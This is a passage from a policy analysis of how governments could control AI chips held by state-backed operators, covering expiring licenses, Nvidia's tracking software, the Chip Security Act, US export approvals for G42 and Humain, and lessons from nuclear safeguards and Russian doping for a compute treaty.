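An issuer could ask for chips instead of access. It could make license renewal conditional on the operator mailing back 20 chips, which the issuer would pick by serial number. If the operator had altered 400 chips in a fleet of 4,000, the chance of at least one being in the sample would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. An operator that refused to send the chips would lose the licenses for its 3,600 unaltered ones, but a government that needed only the altered 400 could accept that loss.

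Trusting a control that nobody has tested against a state is also dangerous. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports because it could catch diversion cheaply. That is reasonable for private buyers in countries that cooperate. But a supplier state might relax its limits for state-owned operators because it believed it could switch the chips off later. If the switch then failed, the operators would have far more computing power than if the supplier had refused to sell.

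### Chips without the feature

None of the chips already in use needs a license to run, and no one can add that requirement without the operator's consent. A software update could add a location check to some of them, but the operator has to install it.

If the world's total computing power grows 3.3 times a year and every new chip carries the feature, older chips would make up 30 percent of the total after one year and 9 percent after two. But Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would first need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. Work that began in January 2027 would then produce results between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Throughout that time, a defense ministry with 4,000 H100s would still have those chips, which lack the controls.

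A license requirement would also give buyers a reason to look for chips from suppliers outside the scheme. American law could impose the requirement on chips from Nvidia and AMD and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but not on Huawei's, so Chinese state clouds running on domestic chips would escape it. Ansari also warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by the time the technology is ready.

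### Hospitals on the same cloud

A national cloud serves many customers. Suppose that a state-owned operator has 10,000 chips, with 2,000 on a prohibited military run and 8,000 working for hospitals, the tax office and banks. If the license issuer knew which chips were on the military run, it could refuse to renew only those 2,000 licenses. But the operator could then move the run onto chips that hospitals had been using. The host government would therefore decide which users lost computing power, even though the issuer had set the size of the cut.

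If the issuer let all 10,000 licenses lapse, both the run and the X-ray service would stop. The damage today would be limited, because patient records, payment systems and most medical equipment run on ordinary processors, but it will grow as public services come to depend on AI. The RAND fallback to 1 percent would hardly help, since a service built for 100 chips cannot run on the equivalent of one.

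The threat to shut down chips is also less credible when the same chips run public services. A host government might reasonably expect that Washington would not shut down an ally's hospitals over a training run. Even Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy, an oil refiner, lasted only about a week. A supplier state could make its threat more credible by requiring the operator, as a condition of sale, to keep public services on separate chips with their own licenses. It would then need a way to check that the operator kept them separate.

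### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

All the controls in place in December 2026 provide information. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service, in 2025. The program is free and open source, and it shows operators where their chips are, whether they are healthy and whether anyone has tampered with their software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It estimates location from signal delays and data that the servers report (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

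On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the program for "non-US Neocloud providers", but gave no start date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia had already made monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The program covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

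Nvidia's requirement fits state-backed operators poorly. The term "neocloud" seems to leave out state telecom companies like China Telecom, and American clouds are exempt. An operator that wants more chips will probably cooperate anyway. A sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that if promising to use the program would help win approval for shipments, "by all means, we're going to do it". An operator that already has all the chips it expects to get has no such reason to cooperate.

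Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would require location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would also have a year to study further methods, including tamper protection and ways to verify what chips are doing, and could require some of them within another two years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026).

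In July, congressional sources expected the Senate to add the bill to the annual defense act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so the bill will very likely become law, but it had not by December 5.

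As drafted, the act allows three methods: site inspections, written statements from companies, or timed signals (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Timed signals are the toughest of these. A written statement is worth little if the operator's own government ordered the breach. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the act expressly does not require a kill switch or a feature that confines a chip to one area. The act would therefore help BIS find diverted chips but give the agency no power to stop them. It also applies only to chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover a breach in Virginia.

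### Objections from Nvidia and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two and a half weeks later makes Foster's account easy to believe, at least for location checks.

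Nvidia's stronger objection concerns security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a hidden way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers, and compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to decode messages and turned out to have serious flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location features. The objection is much weaker there, because a chip can reply to a timed signal without being built to obey remote commands. It is a serious objection to expiring licenses, because an attack that kept the issuer offline for long enough would stop chips around the world.

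Reber accepted software that customers control and choose to use, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence was software of this kind until Nvidia required some customers to use it.

China objected to controls built into chips before any law required them. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one. Within weeks, Chinese officials were reportedly urging companies to avoid the H20. Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers, so the security concern may have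 been partly a pretext.

The concern is still reasonable. A country whose computing depends on licenses from Washington gives Washington the power to shut down part of its economy, and the United States does not accept such dependence itself. In January 2025 BIS issued a phased ban on the sale of cars with Chinese connectivity software, partly because Beijing might use the software to control the cars remotely. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which proposals for AI treaties often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the host's consent and cannot switch off a reactor.

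### Several governments holding the keys

Supporters of expiring licenses answer this objection by saying that no single government should hold the power to refuse one. Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie and colleagues under which all, or most, of a fixed group of governments would have to sign a license.

The number of signatures a license needs determines who can shut down whose chips. If a group has *n* members and a license needs *k* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop a chip. In a group of seven governments where all seven must sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's data centers, which neither Washington nor Beijing would accept. If only four must sign, it would take four refusals. An operator's own government would presumably always sign for it, so an operator whose government had three loyal allies in the group could never lose its licenses.

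A government that didn't sign because it was slow, in the middle of a coup or holding out for a trade concession would also block renewal, just as if it had objected, because the chip checks only for signatures. BIS already needs a unanimous committee vote to take a company off the Entity List, and that committee's members are all departments of one government. Here, renewals would come several times a year, and each would need new signatures.

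Ansari rates shared control as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would belong to the group, how its members would keep their keys or what would happen when one stopped responding. Buyers would also need assurance that the designer had not kept a key. Petrie and colleagues recommend publishing the design of the security circuits, but a foreign government would still have to verify that the chips it received matched the published design.

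The United States would give up the most. American companies design most of the chips, so Washington could keep the power to withhold permission for itself. Under the scheme, it would let other governments withhold permission from chips in Virginia as well as in Riyadh. If it insisted on an exemption for chips at home, the scheme would bind every state-backed operator except the American ones, and China could reasonably call it a disguised export control.

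## Access in exchange for supervision: G42 and Humain

In the Gulf, the United States has offered advanced chips to state-backed operators that accept American conditions, instead of punishing them with sanctions, listings or cutoffs to change their conduct. Its longest-running attempt involves G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirati national security adviser. G42 rents out computing through its Core42 unit, which it formed in 2023 by merging its cloud business with two other units, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026).

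### Leaving Huawei for Microsoft

G42 built its early infrastructure with Chinese partners, including Huawei. US officials once considered putting it on the Entity List over its dealings with Huawei and the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff. The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology, including software to optimize missile flight, had reached China through Huawei and extended the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, according to Middle East Eye, which relayed the story.

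G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also removed Huawei's equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, under an agreement that Microsoft said was binding and backed by both governments. Microsoft is an unusual auditor because it is also G42's investor and supplier, and would lose money if the partnership failed.

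In 2024 another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, took over G42's China fund, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Senate Democrats, who accuse G42 of trying to obscure its ties. The transfer would satisfy a condition that applied only to G42, but it would do little to address concerns about the Emirati state's relationship with China.

### Approval for 35,000 chips

The Biden administration licensed some Nvidia chips for G42, but the Trump administration took longer to decide. In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the Emirates attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the "UAE's national AI champion". A preliminary agreement that month would have let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. But in October the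 United States reportedly approved chips only for American companies' projects in the Emirates.

G42 responded by telling Semafor that its safeguards exceeded what its licenses required. Its data centers use only Western hardware, screen all customers and visitors, and do not employ Chinese nationals. Sensors record activity inside the buildings, and a change in computing load could reveal that a customer was training a very large model, which would help enforce limits on how chips are used. But the records belong to a company whose chairman runs national security, and he would have little reason to report a training run that his own agencies had ordered.

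In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even at the older B200's rating, each company's allotment is over 100 times the threshold in the later remote-access rule. At the price Indosat paid per chip, each allotment would cost about $1.5 billion. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests some details were unsettled when it announced the approvals.

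### The July 2026 rule

Eight months later, BIS removed the license requirement for G42 and Core42. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10, 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. It moved the UAE out of two country groups that the United States associates with weapons proliferation and into Country Group A:5, which includes many of the closest US allies.

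Exporters still need a license to ship advanced chips to the Emirates unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Only the approval for G42 and Core42 has an expiry date.

Removing the license requirement also removed the means of supervision. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that BIS had used conditions in export licenses to restrict Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers, and that those conditions no longer applied. US export regulations generally release a buyer from such conditions once the same goods can ship without a license, so the change probably also applied to chips G42 already had.

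BIS has since closed part of this gap. Its November remote-access rule requires a license when chips will provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and the July rule kept the restrictions based on how chips are used. G42's suppliers therefore presumably need a license if they know it will rent a large cluster to a Chinese firm. But the November rule does not restore the reporting and security conditions or cover Chinese customers below the threshold.

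### Ministries and state-owned companies

The July rule approves Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. It excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors unless BIS approves them separately. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) warns exporters not to assume that the approval of government agencies extends to state-linked companies.

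BIS gives no reason for the distinction, but the way it vets companies suggests one. It decides case by case, based on American security interests and the applicant's past record and ability to comply. A ministry mostly uses its own chips, while a state-owned cloud company rents them to customers BIS may not know. If state ownership were enough, the Emirati government could also get any company approved by buying its shares.

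This makes sense as protection against diversion and remote access, but it does little to prevent use for forbidden purposes. The defense ministry has the most obvious reason to train a targeting model, and it can now get chips without a license. BIS also lifted some restrictions on missile-related uses in the Emirates, although other controls on weapons remain.

### The April deadline

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts. The Federal Register gives that date twice, and the August version of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) also has it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden give the date as April 10 in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

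The rule is less clear about how the companies can keep their approval. According to its introduction, they will have to apply to BIS if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6. But under the regulation itself, the approval ends automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no exception for companies that have become American. A restructured G42 would therefore be wise to get written notice from BIS that its approval continues.

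The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, so a request filed by March 7 should get an answer by the deadline. The Defense and Energy departments, which vote on Entity List decisions, have no formal role. If BIS refused, G42's suppliers would need licenses again, and BIS could attach new conditions to those licenses, but G42 would not face a ban.

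### Becoming an American company

The rule does not define a "U.S. company". If incorporation were enough, G42 could meet the condition by registering a company in the United States. The National (2025) reported that someone had already registered a company called G42 USA in Delaware in January 2025. BIS usually looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which would be a harder test to meet, and a requirement for majority American ownership would be harder still.

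The companies appear to be considering a sale. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Wall Street Journal reported in July that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a US company with mostly American investors. On September 4, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's account of that report, another option was a new entity in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. No deal was publicly known by early December, four months before the deadline.

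If an American company owned G42, US courts could reach more of its records and money, and the new owner could dismiss managers who broke the rules. But the servers would stay in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati authority, and a host government can override a foreign owner, as the Dutch government did at Nexperia in 2025. A sale that left Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman, or gave Americans most of the shares but few of the votes, would change even less.

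Ownership is less secure than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it is attractive because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing, but the eight American companies also depend on a list that BIS can amend, and BIS issued the July rule without public notice or comment.

A sale might also make the United States less willing to punish G42. If American investors owned most of the company, penalties would cost them money, and they could lobby Washington to be lenient. The United States already protects its technology companies in disputes with other governments, and after a sale it could be judging an operator in which Americans had a larger financial interest than Emiratis did.

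Under the condition, an operator's nationality also counts as evidence of good conduct. Amazon's approval in the Emirates has no expiry date, but Chinese universities have used its cloud through intermediaries, apparently lawfully, so an American headquarters doesn't guarantee that an operator knows who its users are.

### Humain

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is more clearly state-owned than G42. In November 2025 it was approved for the same number of chips as G42, about 6 percent of the 600,000 it had announced over three years. According to Just Security, Humain received at least some Blackwell chips that December, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

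The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needed licenses after G42 had stopped needing them. No public evidence shows that G42 had followed its conditions more closely than Humain. The clearest difference was political. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE's upgrade recognized its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including the war against Iran. The bureau also praised Emirati export controls and noted that it has an officer in the country who works with local authorities. Even so, Humain's managers could reasonably conclude that their government's foreign policy matters more to Washington than their compliance record.

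Becoming American would be harder for Humain. G42 already has American shareholders, while the Saudi state set up Humain as its own company and would have to give up control of a central part of its economic plan. BIS would also have less to offer if Humain could not use many more chips. Just Security reports that Humain's executives gave few details of their building plans in a podcast interview in May 2026, and it reports some signs of weaker demand for high-end chips in the region.

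### Warren's objection

The supplier's officials may have reasons to be lenient. In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had helped found. The Senate Democrats' report, citing press accounts, puts the Trump family's immediate share at $187 million or more. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

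The dispute also involves MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer can invest the dollars behind such tokens and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate in the Senate report. The July rule did not put MGX on the approved list, but BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving the firm.

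Elizabeth Warren called the decision a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the committee published, she cited reports that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that technology could reach China. She also wrote that the Emirates is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. She overstated G42's access by claiming that it covered other sensitive technology as well as chips. The rule gives G42 license-free access only to advanced computing goods.

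The Commerce Department publicly justifies the upgrade by citing defense cooperation and the Emirates' commitment to prevent diversion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed Emirati export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not answer when a lawmaker asked whether Lutnick had, according to an August letter from House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the decision would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026).

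The White House denies any conflict of interest. One reply, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. This does not answer the objection, because his sons are also involved in World Liberty. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, gave a better reply at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He said that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, so critics were wrong to assume that the Emirates had received something they could not have got otherwise.

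A CNBC story reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that nothing in the rule shows that the investments influenced it. The timing is also ambiguous, because the administration kept G42 waiting for ten months after the World Liberty deal and removed the license requirement only after the Emirates had backed the administration in a war. But the conflict of interest matters even if the investments had no influence on the rule. If BIS found that G42 had broken its conditions, the officials deciding whether to cut off its chips would work for a president whose family had done business with G42's chairman.

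### When the offer works

G42 gave up its Chinese supplier and gave an American company a seat on its board in exchange for access to American chips. It accepted these terms because only American companies could supply the chips it wanted in large numbers, and because the Emirates relies on the United States for its defense. China has neither of these reasons to accept such terms.

The offer also works only while the operator expects more chips. Suppose a supplier delivers 35,000 chips in seven batches of 5,000. An operator that breaks the conditions after the first batch keeps 5,000 chips and loses the other 30,000. If it waits until the last batch arrives, it keeps all 35,000 and risks only future orders. Deliveries to G42 came slowly, and Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had arrived before July. The new rule did not limit how many chips G42 could buy. Nvidia's supply and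 unfinished buildings still limit G42's purchases, but the April deadline gives G42 a reason to order early.

Washington also has Emirati investment to lose. In exchange for the July upgrade, the Emirates committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, and they have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall. Because the United States depends on Emirati money and military help, it will find it harder to stop deliveries over a breach.

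Outsiders cannot judge whether G42 has kept its side of the agreement, because the detailed conditions are mostly unpublished. In their letter, the House Democrats asked Lutnick for the text of any agreements with the Emirates on diversion. Even the state of the monitoring is unclear. Helberg told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials check for unlawful access to its clusters. After a meeting on March 26, the State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also credited G42 with progress on a secure computing environment that was already running. No breach has been publicly reported since then, which is mildly encouraging, but this could mean either that G42 complied or that nobody looked closely.

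Core42's data centers in the United States are simpler to supervise because American courts can order searches of them without Abu Dhabi's consent. For the same reason, the Emirati government is unlikely to put its most sensitive military work there. Core42 has expanded its US capacity to 60 megawatts, enough to power about 21,000 GB300s at Just Security's estimate of 35,000 per 100 megawatts.

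## International agreements that bind state-run operators

The United States can set conditions for G42 because G42 wants American chips. No supplier has similar leverage over the United States, and China is trying to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. An agreement that both governments signed could cover their operators along with those of other countries. The usual objection is that nobody could enforce it, because a state-run operator does what its government tells it and no higher authority exists to punish the operator against that government's wishes. On this view, the agreement would bind only operators whose governments already wanted to comply.

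Governments keep some promises that no superior can force them to keep, contrary to what the objection assumes. They do so because breaking the promise would harm them too much, for instance if a rival would then break the same promise or a supplier would stop selling to them. Whether that harm is great enough, and comes soon enough, is a question of fact. Nuclear energy and sport both provide evidence, because governments have run the violators in both.

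### How nuclear safeguards work

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) puts its duties on governments, which own many of the world's nuclear plants. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, including the United States and China. Every other member promised never to make one and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, check. The checks, called safeguards, work like this:

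1. The state signs an agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material.
2. It sets up a national accounting office, declares its material and sites, and reports later changes.
3. IAEA inspectors visit the sites to count and weigh the material and take samples. They leave seals and cameras in place between visits.
4. If the figures do not match, the inspectors ask for an explanation or more access. The agency's head reports unresolved problems to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member countries.
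5. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorize force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

The accounts rest on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40 should end with 110. If inspectors find 102, eight kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

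At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear program, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

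The Board has found six states in non-compliance:

| State | Finding | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | UN inspectors dismantled it after Iraq lost the war |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported its predecessor's secret experiment |
| North Korea | 1993 | It produced nuclear weapons |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya had already agreed to give it up |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | A 2015 deal limited it, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 |
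| Syria | 2011 | Israel had bombed the reactor in 2007 |

The Board's finding did not end the program by itself in any of these cases, but only North Korea went on to build weapons. The table also leaves out governments that chose not to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them, and nobody can count those.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992, after declaring that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, inspectors found that samples from its laboratory pointed to several separations over a longer period, so the country might have hidden much more plutonium.

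North Korea's breach proved hard to end. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and then left the treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Council imposed economic sanctions that month, 13 years after the Board's report.

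Iran did more to correct its conduct. In 2002 an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the UN began imposing sanctions in 2006. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and accepted close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto that permanent members can normally use to block new sanctions. Under the deal's "snapback" procedure, any participant could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could not protect Iran from this with a veto, because the sanctions would return by default, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

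The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, Iran restricted inspections and the agency lost track of the material. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the snapback. UN sanctions returned on schedule in September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them.

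For about three years, a government kept its nuclear program within strict limits although nobody had authority over that government. It did so in return for benefits, and it stopped when another government withdrew them. An agreement on compute would need to restrain the countries that provide the benefits as well as those that receive them.

### Russia's doping program

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, relies on national agencies and laboratories to test athletes. In Russia, the testers took part in the cheating. In December 2014, Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of the national agency, RUSADA, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, told German television about organized doping. A WADA commission confirmed much of their account in November 2015 and found that the Moscow laboratory had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's team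 arrived.

The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, fled to the United States. In 2016 he said that during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, security service officers had opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles at night so that his staff could replace athletes' urine with clean samples. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for WADA, found tiny scratches inside the bottle caps and concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had benefited from schemes to hide doping. Ansari hopes that chips will likewise show signs of tampering even if they fail to prevent it, but the scratches became useful only after Rodchenkov had talked and outsiders could examine the bottles.

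The penalties came slowly and unevenly. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant in 2015, but at the time it had to leave most penalties to sports bodies. The athletics federation banned Russia's team for more than seven years. The International Olympic Committee let most Russian competitors into the 2016 Games. In 2018 it barred the Russian flag and anthem but let 168 Russians compete as neutrals. Vitaly Mutko, who was sports minister during the Sochi Games, became deputy prime minister in October 2016.

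In April 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced a standard that set penalties in advance and let the Court of Arbitration for Sport, in Switzerland, settle disputes. That September it reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. Russia did so in January 2019, but WADA's experts found that someone had deleted and altered records. WADA imposed a four-year ban on Russia's flag and on Russia hosting major events. The court cut the ban to two years, and more than 300 Russians competed at the Tokyo Olympics under the initials of their Olympic committee.

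Russia only partly returned to compliance. Its athletics federation rebuilt its anti-doping program under outside supervision and regained its membership in 2023. Even the altered data helped sports bodies punish more than 200 athletes. But WADA found RUSADA non-compliant again in 2023 because Russian sports law conflicted with the world code, and still listed it as non-compliant in 2025. By then most sports had restricted Russian teams over the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little to gain from obeying WADA.

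WADA also relied on a national government's word in a case that divided the United States and China. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's public security ministry reported traces of it in a hotel kitchen, the national agency cleared the swimmers, and WADA, which could not visit during the pandemic, accepted the explanation. A Swiss prosecutor later found that WADA had acted reasonably. The United States was unconvinced and withheld its annual contribution of about $3.6 million. The explanation may well be true, but WADA had no way to convince a suspicious government without its own inspectors.

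### What a compute agreement would need

Russia's ministers could deny ordering anything, and a government could likewise deny ordering a prohibited training run. A treaty can make that denial irrelevant by holding each government responsible for preventing violations by every operator on its territory. Proof that the run took place would then be enough to establish a violation, whether it used the state cloud, the defense ministry's servers or a private start-up's.

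The government also needs a regulator that does not work for the operator. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States and China have joined, requires an effective separation between the nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A South Korean case shows why. In 2004, South Korea admitted that scientists at its state nuclear research institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The center responsible for nuclear controls was part of the same institute until the government moved it out in autumn 2004. It became a separate body in 2006. The IAEA Board criticized South Korea but did not report it to the Security Council.

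South Korea's government says the scientists acted without its knowledge. A separate regulator is most useful in cases like that, where an operator breaks a rule that the government wants obeyed. It would have been little help in Russia, where the ministry, the laboratory and the security service worked together. When a government orders the breach, the agreement needs inspectors who do not work for that government.

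Inspectors could count chips more exactly than plutonium, but they would also need to account for how the chips' time was used. Diverting plutonium requires removing it from storage, while a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack. A data center with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs used 5 million and the chips were idle or under repair for 760,000, the remaining 1.44 million are unexplained, which is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month.

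An operator could hide a military run by declaring it as weather forecasting. To catch this, inspectors could rerun short stretches of randomly chosen declared jobs on chips they trust and check whether the results match. If a fifth of the declared hours are false and the inspectors test 20 hours, they have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one false hour (1 − 0.8²⁰). The operator would have to keep the data and the partly trained model for every job and let outsiders use them, which neither an army nor an AI company would like. Ansari thinks this kind of proof still needs research, because existing methods are not yet provably secure or practical for the largest runs.

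Whistleblowers could reveal information left out of the records, as they did in Russia. Employees would need a way to contact the inspectors without going through their own government, and probably a promise of asylum.

The treaty should specify the consequences from the start, and they should take effect unless the members vote to stop them. For example, if inspectors report an unexplained run, the host could have 60 days to account for it. If it fails to, chip suppliers would stop deliveries until the inspectors certify that the run has ended and the host has deleted the model. The operator's government would then gain nothing by delaying a vote. North Korea's departure suggests that a country leaving the treaty should also have to return the chips it received as a member or keep them under inspection. Otherwise, it could collect the chips first and then leave.

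### What the published proposals provide

Many proposals for AI agreements borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some deal better than others with a government that breaks the rules itself. Haydn Belfield's 2025 plan, one of several that Ansari reviews, would set up an international AI agency to certify each country's system for regulating advanced AI. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Because the agency would judge governments, it would not have to prove anything about a particular operator. If a government exempted its own army's training runs, the agency could refuse certification. But losing access to imports would not deter a country that makes enough chips at home. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop advanced AI in a joint project, which would leave the agency policing its own most powerful members.

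In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit all development above a set amount of compute and could order a pause. Several existing institutes are government offices. The American one is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. A pause order against a federal project would therefore have to come from a junior part of the same administration. Audits by another country's institute would avoid this problem if the host country let the auditors in.

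Ramiah and colleagues' 2025 design for a "Global Compute Pause Button" would put much of the enforcement into the hardware. Tamper-proof chips would stop after a permitted number of operations, so a government project would run out of compute without anyone having to confront the government. The design depends on chips that can withstand tampering by the state that owns them, and no one has made such a chip.

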